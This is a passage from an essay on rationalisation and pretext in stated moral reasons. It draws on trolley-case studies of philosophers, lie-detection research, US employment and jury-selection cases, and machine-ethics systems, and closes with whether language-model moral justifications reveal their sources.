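The contact principle gave a different result. Most people could state it, but many were unwilling to endorse it once they had. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive" than the pushing, and added that this was hard to justify. Cushman and colleagues infer that contact had affected these verdicts without conscious reasoning, and that people worked out the principle only when they had to justify their verdicts.

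If that is right, people who cite the correct principle may have discovered it only after making their judgments. Someone who names the action principle may have reasoned from it, or she may have compared the two stories afterward and seen how they differed, as any observer could. Cushman and colleagues therefore say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at showing that it took place.

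Even someone who knows which principle she follows may be unable to say why she holds it. Jonathan Haidt asked people why it was wrong for a brother and sister in a story to have sex, and found that some stood by their verdict after running out of reasons. He called this moral dumbfounding. Cushman and colleagues point out that such people may know exactly which principle they are following, that siblings shouldn't have sex, but be unable to explain it. Other critics doubt that most of them lack an explanation. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants didn't believe the story's claim that no harm would come of it. These people had a reason for their verdict, although the interviewer had ruled it out.

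### Philosophers and the doctrine of double effect

Professional philosophers spend years stating principles and checking them against cases, so we might expect them to know which principles they hold and why. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested them on two of the most familiar cases in ethics. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading towards five people, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Many people think flipping the switch is acceptable, and most think pushing the man is wrong.

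The orthodox explanation of the difference, which many philosophers reject, is the intention principle, traditionally called the doctrine of double effect. If you push the man, you harm him as a means of saving the five, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect of diverting the boxcar.

Someone who judges these cases by a settled principle should reach the same verdicts whichever case she reads first. But people who read Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch and object to pushing the man, while many who read Push first object to both. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) reports that, in general, order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just condemned another act. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, order affected philosophers as much as everyone else. Of the philosophers who read Push first, 73 per cent gave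 both cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of those who read Switch first.

At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked about the doctrine itself, without mentioning boxcars. They asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others was morally better than, worse than or the same as saving them with one person's death as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 per cent answered "worse", which endorses the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first (p = .02). Both groups had read both cases by then, so they had the same information.

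In his blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel interprets this as rationalisation, in which order influenced the philosophers' verdicts and some of them then accepted or rejected the doctrine to match. Leaving chance aside, the gap of 16 percentage points means that order changed the answers of at least 16 philosophers in every 100. The other 84 may have answered as they would have done anyway.

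The effect was larger when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, in which two people do the same bad thing, with harmless results for one and disastrous results for the other. When both orders encouraged philosophers to distinguish between the cases in each pair, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both orders discouraged it. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

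Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't ask anybody why they accepted the doctrine, so they didn't catch any philosopher giving a false explanation. A philosopher defending the doctrine would probably say that it is wrong to use people as tools, without mentioning that she had read Switch first. She couldn't have known that this mattered, because she saw the cases in only one order.

In the comments on the post, Jeremy Pierce objected that Schwitzgebel had treated the proper method of ethics as a fallacy. Some philosophers think we should begin with our verdicts about particular cases and then look for the principle behind them. Schwitzgebel replied that people may well arrive at a true principle by rationalising, but he objected that the verdicts behind it depended on something the philosophers themselves would regard as irrelevant.

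If Pierce is right about method, a philosopher could truthfully say that she accepts the doctrine because it fits her verdicts on Push and Switch, but her explanation would leave out what had swayed those verdicts. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the standard methods of ethics against sceptics who draw on studies like this one. He asks whether philosophers' verdicts about cases are worth relying on, and they could be even if philosophers don't know what produces them.

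### A failure to replicate

A larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), did not replicate the effect on the doctrine. It surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The order of the cases again influenced their verdicts. Across the whole sample, 24 per cent of those who read Switch first gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 per cent of those who read Push first. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The order effect was no smaller among them, or among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had stable opinions about them.

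But the order of the cases hardly changed the philosophers' answers about the doctrine. Of those who read Switch first, 59 per cent supported it, compared with 62 per cent of those who read it second. This difference was in the opposite direction from the 16-point difference in 2012. The confidence interval ran from 12 points in the new direction to 6 points in the 2012 direction, so it excluded the original result.

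The new questionnaire left out the cases about moral luck and put questions about a deadly disease and a nuclear accident between the boxcar cases and the question about the doctrine. Half the questionnaires replaced Push with Drop, a case in which a lever drops the man onto the track. Only 66 philosophers both answered under conditions close to the original ones and said they hadn't come across such research before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider this group too small to settle whether the first result was a fluke.

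There were other signs that the choice of cases can affect which principles people accept. Philosophers who had read Drop were more likely than those who had read Push to say that harming someone personally, face to face, is morally better than doing it at a distance (32 against 22 per cent). Among the philosophers, though, this was the only one of four such comparisons to reach statistical significance. Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect after Push than after Drop (60 against 50 per cent), although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. These non-philosophers may have disliked the physical contact in Push and then accepted a principle that seemed to justify their dislike.

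The evidence is therefore much better for the first step in Schwitzgebel's account than for the second. Irrelevant features of a questionnaire influence philosophers' verdicts on cases, and expertise doesn't seem to protect them. Those verdicts may sometimes influence the principles that philosophers accept, but the figures of 46 and 62 per cent aren't enough on their own to establish this.

### Principles that suit the occasion

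People often care what a principle would require of them, and this may affect whether they accept it. Halper discusses an example from the philosopher Emer O'Hagan, in which a woman who believes in helping others sees her colleague Ted trying to open his office door while carrying a load of books and a hot coffee. She notices that she will miss the lift if she helps him. It then strikes her that she has no duty to help Ted, because he would never go out of his way for her. She would probably be sincere in citing this principle, but she might have rejected it if the lift had been further away.

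Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues looked for this kind of selectiveness in *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009). They asked participants whether it would be permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger number of people, and gave the man either a stereotypically white or a stereotypically black name. Political liberals were more likely to endorse consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, when the name suggested the victim was white. More conservative participants showed no such difference. But in another study, more conservative participants were more willing to accept the unintended killing of civilians when the dead were Iraqis than when they were Americans.

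When liberals read both versions, the name in the first influenced their answer, and they gave the same answer for the second. So they seem to have regarded their principle as a general one, which makes it a rationalisation and not a pretext. An observer who heard them cite the principle could therefore have predicted their second answer. If they had also explained why they held it, they would presumably have talked about saving lives, and the observer would have learnt nothing about the role of the name.

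### How often people are wrong

Experimenters who want to show that people can be mistaken about their reasons naturally choose influences that nobody would notice or want to mention. Successful experiments of this kind prove that such mistakes happen, but we can't use them to estimate how common the mistakes are outside the laboratory.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues measured how accurately people could report what influenced their more everyday choices, in five studies with 1,144 participants. In two of the studies, each person made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated by fitting mathematical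 models to the choices. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices, and the average correlation was 0.57.

About half of the renters had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Excluding those renters, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Those who had used a particular mental shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't.

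Nisbett and Wilson's theory allows for some of this success, since it holds that people report their influences accurately when these are noticeable and plausible, as a home's size and kitchen are. But the theory also implies that an outsider could do just as well. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer and offered the observer money for accurately describing the weights behind them. The participants described their own weights more accurately than the observers did. Some of this advantage may have come from what participants already knew about their tastes. A person who has always hated traffic, for example, can know that it affects her choices without watching herself choose. The source of the advantage matters little to someone deciding whether to ask people for their reasons, because the participants were still better sources than observers who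 had seen every choice.

Explaining why one adopted a principle is harder than the renters' task. The renters made the same kind of choice 100 times, and the experimenters, who had already picked out the nine features that could matter, questioned them straight afterwards. A doctor usually adopts a rule once, perhaps twenty years before anyone asks about it, and has no list of possible influences. She is still likely to be right if the main influence was obvious and she thought about it at the time. If Adler watched a patient miss the chance to put his affairs in order, and decided that night never to withhold a diagnosis, there is no particular reason to doubt her account. The experiments give more reason for doubt if the rule grew out of a series of small decisions, or if the speaker would be ashamed of the true explanation.

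### When an invented reason becomes a real one

Asking people for their reasons can also change what they prefer. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) invited people to evaluate two types of poster and take one home. Those who first thought about the reasons for their preferences tended to choose a different type from the others, and were less satisfied with their choice three weeks later. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible reasons. Moran hopes that people who consider why they hold an attitude will make up their minds. These participants may have done so, but apparently on grounds that didn't matter much to them later.

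Fiery Cushman, who worked on both the experiments about principles and the studies of philosophers, takes a more hopeful view in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, not from reasoning about how to get what they want. These can contain useful information that people have never put into words. When people rationalise, they work out which beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, and then often adopt them. Cushman argues that this makes the information available for later reasoning, so an explanation that is wrong about why someone acted can still improve what they do next.

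Suppose Brandt disclosed every diagnosis because he feared lawsuits, but told himself he did it so that patients could plan. After some years he might come to care whether they can plan, and begin to disclose diagnoses even when nobody could sue him. His explanation would still be wrong about why he adopted the rule, but it would now be a good guide to his conduct. McGeer would say that he had lived up to it. The liberals in the study by Uhlmann and colleagues also stuck to a principle they had adopted for another reason, though only for the next question. The study of people choosing posters suggests that an invented reason doesn't always last, so an observer can't assume that Brandt's reason now guides his conduct just because he believes it.

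A sincere explanation of why someone adopted a principle can therefore be wrong in a way that merely citing the principle can't. A person who cites a principle claims only to accept it, and she can usually settle that by considering whether she does, although the moral survey shows how easily some people lose track. If she explains why she adopted it, she also makes a claim about what influenced her earlier. The philosophers who read Push first may have been right that they rejected the doctrine of double effect, and still not have known that they might have accepted it if the pages had been in a different order.

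An observer who wants to know what led Brandt to his rule should ask why he adopted it, when he did, and what was happening at the hospital at the time. Brandt may accurately remember that the hospital had lost a lawsuit the month before, yet sincerely insist that the lawsuit had nothing to do with his decision.

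## Whether observers can tell a real reason from a pretext

Suppose instead that Brandt knows fear of lawsuits led him to his rule, but tells the inspector that he adopted it so that patients could plan. She could try to judge from the way he talks whether he is lying, question him about how he came to adopt the rule, or set aside what he says and examine what he did. Psychologists have tested the first two approaches, and American courts have long experience with the third.

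### Listening for a lie

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average they judged 54 per cent of statements correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

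So a listener's impression that someone is lying is weak evidence that he is. These listeners disbelieved 47 per cent of the lies and 39 per cent of the truths, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If the inspector started with even odds and then learnt only that a typical listener had disbelieved Brandt, she should put the odds that he was lying at about 6 to 5. Bond and DePaulo don't consider the ability trivial, since the effect is about as large as the typical effect in social psychology, or slightly larger. But it is much too small to settle whether a particular person is lying.

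The figure of 54 per cent also depends on how many of the speakers are lying. Experimenters usually make half the statements lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data with this in mind. If listeners judged as before, they would be right about 60 per cent of the time when nine speakers in ten were honest and about 48 per cent when nine in ten were lying, even though their ability to tell lies from truths would be the same.

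The hospital couldn't solve this problem by finding a more perceptive inspector. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that when Bond and DePaulo analysed individual judges, most scored close to the average, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best score, about 75 per cent, was no higher than the best score they would have expected if all the judges had guessed.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) discusses one proposed explanation, that people judge by a false stereotype of how liars behave. If that were the only problem, the inspector could learn the right signs. But liars may show few signs of any kind, in which case she would need to ask something that made lying harder.

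### Asking how someone planned it

*The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) notes that planned lies are harder to detect than spontaneous ones. It examines whether interviewers can overcome this by mixing expected questions with unexpected ones, for which liars cannot prepare answers.

Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2013), in *True and false intentions*, expected questions about planning to be especially useful. Someone with a cover story has usually prepared an account of what she is going to do but not of how she came to plan it, whereas an honest person can remember the planning.

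The experimenters recruited 70 students in Gothenburg. Half planned to buy two gifts in a large shopping mall. The other half planned to leave a memory stick of supposedly illegal material on a shelf in one of the mall's shops, and prepared a cover story about shopping in case anybody stopped them. Each group had ten minutes to plan, with maps and internet access. The experimenters intercepted all the students before they set off, and told those with the memory stick to use their cover story. Everyone therefore claimed to be going shopping, and the interviewers didn't know who was telling the truth.

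The interviewers asked five questions about what the students intended to do, then six about how they had planned it, such as which part had been hardest. Both groups found the planning questions less expected. The table shows averages for the answers to the main question of each kind. Two coders rated the answers' detail and clarity from 1 to 7.

| | Truth-tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions: number of words | 99 | 113 |
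| Planning: number of words | 116 | 65 |
| Intentions: detail | 3.66 | 3.36 |
| Planning: detail | 3.49 | 2.32 |
| Intentions: clarity | 5.04 | 3.29 |
| Planning: clarity | 4.56 | 2.94 |

As Sooniste and colleagues had predicted, the answers of liars and truth-tellers differed significantly in length and detail only when the questions were about planning. Clarity, which the coders judged largely by how specific an answer was, differed in answers about both planning and intentions. The researchers suggest that liars might mention "fruit" where truth-tellers mention "bananas". They had expected no difference in clarity for intentions, but it was at least as large as the difference for planning. The expected question, about intentions, was therefore more useful than their theory implied.

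These are averages, and individual answers varied widely. The length of truth-tellers' answers about planning had a standard deviation of 77 words, so some honest answers were probably as short as a typical lie. Sooniste and colleagues didn't measure how many students an interviewer could have classified correctly, which is what the inspector would want to know.

Later results conflict. Sooniste (2015), in *Discriminating Between True and False Intentions*, reports that truth-tellers said more than liars about how they planned to carry out their intentions, and considers this kind of questioning promising. But *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (2019) found no evidence that liars' and truth-tellers' answers differed in plausibility or detail, whether people or a computer coded them. The unexpected questions did produce longer answers than the expected ones. In two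 earlier studies that Sooniste and colleagues describe, one of passengers at a British airport and one of soldiers and police officers playing undercover agents, statements about false intentions were less plausible than statements about true ones but just as detailed. Interviewers therefore have good reason to ask about planning, but they shouldn't treat a short answer as proof of a lie.

The method would probably work less well on Brandt than on the students, who had to invent the planning because they had never planned the shopping trip they described. Brandt did adopt his rule, so he can truthfully describe the week he adopted it, the colleagues he consulted and the wording he rejected, and lie only about its purpose. The inspector would do better to ask which patients he had in mind and what exceptions he considered. A doctor who was worried about lawsuits would have thought mostly about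 the patients most likely to sue, and he might not have another answer ready.

An honest doctor could also do badly. Sooniste and colleagues acknowledge that people may form some intentions without planning, as when they drive to work. If Adler adopted her rule in a single evening twenty years ago, she might have almost nothing to say about how she planned it.

### How courts test an employer's reason

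American judges use a procedure from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) to decide whether an employer's stated reason is a pretext for discrimination. An aircraft manufacturer had laid off Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist. He believed the company was racist and joined a protest in which activists stalled their cars on the roads to its plant during the morning rush. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing his part in illegal protests.

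The procedure has three steps:

1. The worker has to show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer has to give a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for rejecting him.
3. The worker then has a chance to show that this reason was a pretext.

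The first step rules out two of the most common innocent explanations, that the worker was unqualified and that there was no job. At the second step, the employer has to offer evidence of a reason but doesn't have to convince the judge that it acted on that reason. Even so, the stated reason gives the worker a specific claim to challenge. Green could look for white employees who had done something similar and kept their jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court said this kind of evidence would show pretext, and sent the case back to give him a fair chance to produce it.

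Even if the worker disproves the stated reason, he may not have shown the real one. This happened to Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at St. Mary's, a halfway house in Missouri. He had a satisfactory record until new managers took over in 1984. They disciplined him repeatedly, demoted him and finally dismissed him for threatening his supervisor. The trial judge did not accept that the stated reasons were the real ones. St. Mary's had punished no other supervisor for his subordinates' violations, it had overlooked violations by Hicks's colleagues that were as bad or worse, and his supervisor had deliberately provoked the quarrel. But the judge ruled against Hicks because he had proved a campaign to get rid of him without proving that the motive was racial rather than personal.

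In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a worker who disproves all of an employer's stated reasons must still prove discrimination. An appeals court had thought that disproving them entitled Hicks, the worker, to win. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the worker had to prove discrimination even if the employer's reason was "obviously contrived", although disproving that reason would often help him considerably.

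Suppose a judge initially gives the stated reason a probability of 50 per cent, a personal grudge 30 per cent and race 20 per cent. If Hicks disproves the stated reason and no other evidence favours either alternative, the grudge rises to 60 per cent and race to 40 per cent. Hicks still loses, because he has to show that race was more likely than not the real reason.

The dissenting justices complained that this rule benefits employers who lie. They also thought it unfair to make workers refute every innocent reason a judge might find in the record. Scalia replied that a company usually has to rely on an employee's account of his own state of mind, and that a judge can disbelieve that account even when nobody has lied.

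The majority was right that disproving one reason doesn't prove another. But an employer's false reason may itself be evidence of what it was hiding, because a manager has more to fear from admitting to racism than from admitting to a grudge. If, to use invented figures, he would give a false reason 90 per cent of the time to hide racism and 60 per cent of the time to hide a grudge, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. That would move the odds of race against a grudge from 2:3 to even. Hicks would still narrowly lose, because he had to show that race was more likely than not the reason.

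The inspector would face the same difficulty after catching Brandt in a lie. If Brandt didn't adopt his rule so that patients could plan, he may have adopted it to avoid lawsuits or copied it from a senior colleague he wanted to impress.

### One reason for either choice

Lawyers in American trials can use peremptory challenges to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these challenges to exclude people because of race. If the defence shows grounds for suspicion, the prosecutor has to give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

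Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested how far race-neutral reasons for striking a juror can be trusted. They asked college students, law students and practising attorneys to imagine prosecuting a black man for robbery and aggravated assault, with one challenge left. One of the two remaining jurors was a journalist who had written about police misconduct. The other was sceptical about statistics, a problem for the prosecution because the case relied on DNA evidence. Sommers and Norton designed the two to be equally unattractive to a prosecutor. For some participants the journalist was black and the sceptic white, and for others the races were reversed.

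Morrison reports in *Negotiating peremptory challenges* that participants struck the journalist 77 per cent of the time when he was black and 53 per cent when he was white. They struck the juror who was sceptical about statistics 47 per cent of the time when he was black and 23 per cent when he was white. Yet 96 per cent gave either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the other juror's scepticism as their most important reason, and participants hardly ever mentioned race.

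Leaving chance aside, at least 24 of every 77 people who struck the black journalist would have struck the other man if the races had been reversed. The rest may have struck the journalist for the reason they gave. A judge who heard one of these people say that the journalist might distrust the police would not know which group the speaker belonged to. The reason was a good one, and the speaker may well have believed that it applied, but as with Brandt's sincere approval of letting patients plan, that didn't show that the speaker acted on it.

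*On Race, Judgment, and Ideology* (Sommers, 2007) concludes that lawyers' justifications are unlikely to help anyone identify the influence of race. That seems right for choices as close as this one, but Sommers and Norton deliberately made it close. If one juror had been the defendant's cousin, race would presumably have mattered much less, and the stated reason would have been more trustworthy.

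The experiment also doesn't show how many participants were lying. Sommers thinks that people are often unaware that race has influenced them, and unwilling to admit it when they are aware. The reason they give is a rationalisation if they are unaware of the influence, and a pretext if they are hiding it. Practising lawyers have another motive to hide it, because they will lose the challenge if they admit it. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who says of these hearings that "pretext is the name of the game here."

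Observers who compare many choices can detect motives that a single justification hides. In *It's Still about Race*, DeCamp and DeCamp (2020) studied 2,542 prospective jurors in 89 Mississippi trials, matching black people with white people who were similar in other recorded respects. Prosecutors were 4.51 times as likely to remove the black people, while defence lawyers were 4.21 times as likely to remove the white people. Matching can't rule out unrecorded differences, such as how a person behaved in court. But it is hard to think of one that would lead prosecutors to remove black jurors and defence lawyers to remove white jurors, unless lawyers on both sides were using race to predict how people would vote.

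DeCamp and DeCamp also describe a study of 173 death-penalty trials in North Carolina, in which prosecutors struck 52.6 per cent of the eligible black jurors and 25.7 per cent of the others. Prosecutors had only to give a believable reason for each strike, and in the thirty years after *Batson*, the state's appellate courts decided 114 cases under that ruling without finding a substantive violation by the prosecution.

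### Tests that don't rely on the speaker

An observer can test a stated reason without deciding whether the speaker is honest. She can check when the reason first came up, whether the speaker applies it to similar cases, whether it changes, and what the speaker does when it no longer applies.

A reason can't have produced a decision that came before it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered why Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. But internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court concluded that the official reason was contrived and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department,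 without saying what the real reason was.

Evidence that an agent knew a reason before acting proves less than evidence that he learned it afterward. Brandt may have known since medical school that informed patients can plan, so he could have adopted the rule for that reason, but he could also have ignored it until he needed something to tell the inspector. Timing also often fits several motives. Green applied for the job after he had protested illegally and spoken out about discrimination, so the date of his rejection fitted both the company's explanation and his own. Hicks's troubles began when new managers arrived, which suggests that the managers caused them but doesn't show whether they disliked him personally or disliked his race.

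An observer can check a stated reason for consistency by finding someone else to whom it applies equally well and asking whether the speaker treated that person the same way. This check was important in the case of Curtis Flowers, a black man whom Mississippi tried six times for the same four murders. Guo (2026) reports in *Batson's Blind Spot* that the district attorney struck 41 of the 42 black prospective jurors he could have removed. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that he had violated *Batson*. As DeCamp and DeCamp explain, the Court compared black prospective jurors he had struck with white ones who had given similar answers but whom he had not struck.

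A comparison like this shows that the stated reason wasn't enough by itself to produce the decision. If race is the only obvious difference between the two people, it is the most likely explanation. But observers can't always find two people who are similar enough. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the ruling, called the Flowers case "likely one of a kind". Speakers can also create differences. DeCamp and DeCamp note that prosecutors sometimes question certain jurors more closely than others so that they will have an objective-sounding reason to give if somebody challenges their decision.

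Consistency is also better evidence of how someone applies a principle than of why they adopted it. Suppose the employer who wanted to keep out older workers required applicants to have a degree from the last ten years, and said that this was to keep the firm's knowledge up to date. The employer could apply the rule to every applicant, and a judge who compared individual applicants would find no inconsistency. She would have to ask whether the employer cared about up-to-date knowledge in other decisions, such as whether to pay for training.

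Explanations that change are suspicious when the speaker seems to choose them to fit the result. Suppose a prosecutor says on Monday that distrust of the police matters more than distrust of statistics, and on Tuesday that it matters less, and both rankings exclude a black juror. Neither ranking is likely to be why he struck those jurors. Sommers and Norton's participants changed their priorities in this way as a group, but each made only one choice, so nobody could have caught an individual doing it. An observer therefore needs to see several decisions by the same person, or several explanations of the same decision.

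People also change their explanations for innocent reasons. The donor who wanted to help people, impress her friends and save tax might truthfully mention a different aim each time someone asked. An observer has more reason for suspicion when a new explanation contradicts an earlier one, or appears only after someone has disproved the earlier one. A consistent explanation is weak evidence of honesty, because a liar can also rehearse one story and stick to it.

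The remaining test is to see what the speaker does when the stated reason is absent. If a hospital says it bars older nurses from lifting patients because it has no hoists, but keeps the ban after buying some, the lack of hoists no longer explains the ban. It may still have been the original reason. The hospital may not have reviewed the policy, or may since have found another reason for it. The test is more convincing if the hospital defends the ban even after someone points out that it now has hoists.

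This matters for principles because people adopt them partly to avoid thinking through every case. Adler might disclose a diagnosis to a patient with dementia who could no longer plan, just because she follows her rule. An inspector who watched only that consultation would wrongly conclude that she didn't care about planning. The inspector could instead ask both doctors to consider an exception for such patients. Adler should at least be interested, since she would give up nothing she cares about, while Brandt would first want to know whether the families could sue.

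## What a fluent justification from a machine shows

Some machines have decision procedures that an inspector could read directly, without questioning the machine. Researchers in machine ethics have designed systems that work out in explicit steps whether an action is allowed, and those steps also serve as the justification. Language models produce justifications too, often more eloquent ones, but a reader can't assume that they describe the process that produced the model's behaviour.

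### Machines that state their reasons

Olson's Kantian logic, which represents a maxim as an action done for a purpose, also tests whether acting on that maxim is permissible. A machine using the logic would assume that the agent wills a world in which everyone with her purpose acts as she does, and that she acts on her own maxim in that world. If these assumptions contradict each other, the maxim is impermissible.

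In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay her. The machine needs some background facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise gets the money only if the listener believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. In the imagined world, the other person also makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises to repay, and Karli can't get the money by making one. But by acting on her maxim, she wills that she can. She would be willing a contradiction, so the machine rules the promise out.

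If the machine then printed this proof as its justification, the proof would be accurate. Without the fact about when people believe promises, there would be no contradiction and the verdict would change. The verdict also depends on the purpose. Olson contrasts Karli murdering Jan with a knife to get a job and Karli cutting into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. The logic forbids the murder and permits the surgery.

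But the machine takes the purpose as given. Olson assumes that something else has already formulated the maxim, and acknowledges this as a limitation. If somebody described the murder as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but leaves out what matters, the logic might permit it. Brandt could enter Adler's maxim, and the machine would correctly prove something about a maxim that wasn't his. He might not even need to lie, because his own maxim would probably pass too. If everyone who wanted to avoid lawsuits disclosed diagnoses, disclosure would presumably still prevent lawsuits.

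In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim pay more attention to whether the stated reasons are the right ones. They represent an action as a plan to do something if certain conditions hold. The agent regards these conditions as sufficient reason to act, and the plan must be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning.

Hooker and Kim give the example of an ambulance driver who uses his siren, with no emergency, because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If he would also use it when engine trouble made him late to collect his children, the appointment isn't his true reason. His true reasons are that he badly needs to be on time, that he will be late without the siren and that he can get away with using it. This matters because Hooker and Kim ask whether someone's reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the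 same thing. A plan to use the siren only when late to meet his boss passes this test, since few drivers are ever in that position in heavy traffic, but the more general plan fails because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver in a hurry turned on the siren. A driver who wants to justify himself therefore has a motive to describe his reasons too narrowly.

Hooker and Kim apply the method to a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine. One of its rules is to tell a supervisor when a patient has missed a dose, provided the patient gave informed consent to this. They say such a machine can explain what it did by citing the general plan behind the rule it followed. This explanation is more informative than the rule alone, and anyone with access to the code could check it.

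Hooker and Kim don't think the reason belongs to the machine, and write that "the human programmer is the agent." A human also has to identify the plans and supply the facts. Suppose one programmer requires consent because she respects patients, and another because the hospital's lawyers insisted. They could write identical code, and the machine would print identical explanations. The explanation would be the machine's in the sense that it states the conditions that determined the output. But the aim behind the rule would be the programmer's, and the printout wouldn't mention it. An inspector who read the code would still have to ask the programmer the question she had asked Brandt.

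A machine that learnt its rule from examples may have no such aim. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learnt from a medical ethicist. In each case, the ethicist rated how far the options satisfied or violated duties such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm, then said which option was right. The program searched for a formula that fitted all her verdicts, to predict what she would advise in new cases.

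According to Hooker and Kim, the developers' method produced a rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and involves either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. A program that follows this rule can output it exactly. But the ethicist may never have thought of it, just as many people judged the boxcar cases by a principle they couldn't state. In that case, the rule would explain the machine's advice even though it was never anyone's reason for giving it.

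### A system that has learnt what good reasons sound like

Developers shape language models as well. *Governing AI through character*, which examines the public documents of the AI company Anthropic, observes that the company's judgments often enter early, through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. But when a patient asks the hospital's assistant why it told her about a tumour, its answer may draw more on the human writing the model learnt from, in which people who disclose bad news often say that patients need time to plan.

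That could be enough to make the sentence likely, whatever else influences what the assistant discloses. In Olson's logic, the steps in the justification are the ones that lead to the verdict. A language model can produce a verdict and then a justification people commonly give for such verdicts. The verdict and the justification may have the same source, but the quality of the writing doesn't show that they do. Without further evidence, an observer can't rule out that the assistant is like the imitator, whose explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1. This is true even if a language model can have aims.

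A good explanation may still make a strong impression. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reviews research on why people see chatbots as human-like. Displays of emotion, personal opinions and a confident tone make this more likely, particularly when the conversation is about moral advice. A system trained on human conversation can easily produce all three.

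### How people rate machine justifications

In a Turing test, a computer passes if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A Moral Turing Test limits the conversation to morality. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues pointed out that a machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than people do. They therefore also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are morally better.

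In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on OpenAI's GPT-4, now a fairly old model. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten actions was or wasn't wrong. Some actions were harmful, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and others were only unconventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer about each action with GPT-4's first answer. They then showed the pairs to American adults, 286 of whom were included in the final analysis, without mentioning that a computer had written any of the answers.

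On the robbery, the student wrote that the man's "intentions were wrong from the beginning" and that he had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4's answer was that the threat violated the passer-by's right to safety and autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would continue a cycle of addiction and harm.

For each pair, participants said which answer they agreed with more and which author was more intelligent, trustworthy or virtuous, the better person, and so on, or expressed no preference. The median participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in three more pairs than they chose the student. The margin was two pairs for agreement and rationality, and one for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. Only seven participants guessed that some authors weren't human.

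The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four-fifths of the participants were right more than half the time. So GPT-4 did well in the comparative test but failed this one, perhaps partly because its answers seemed better.

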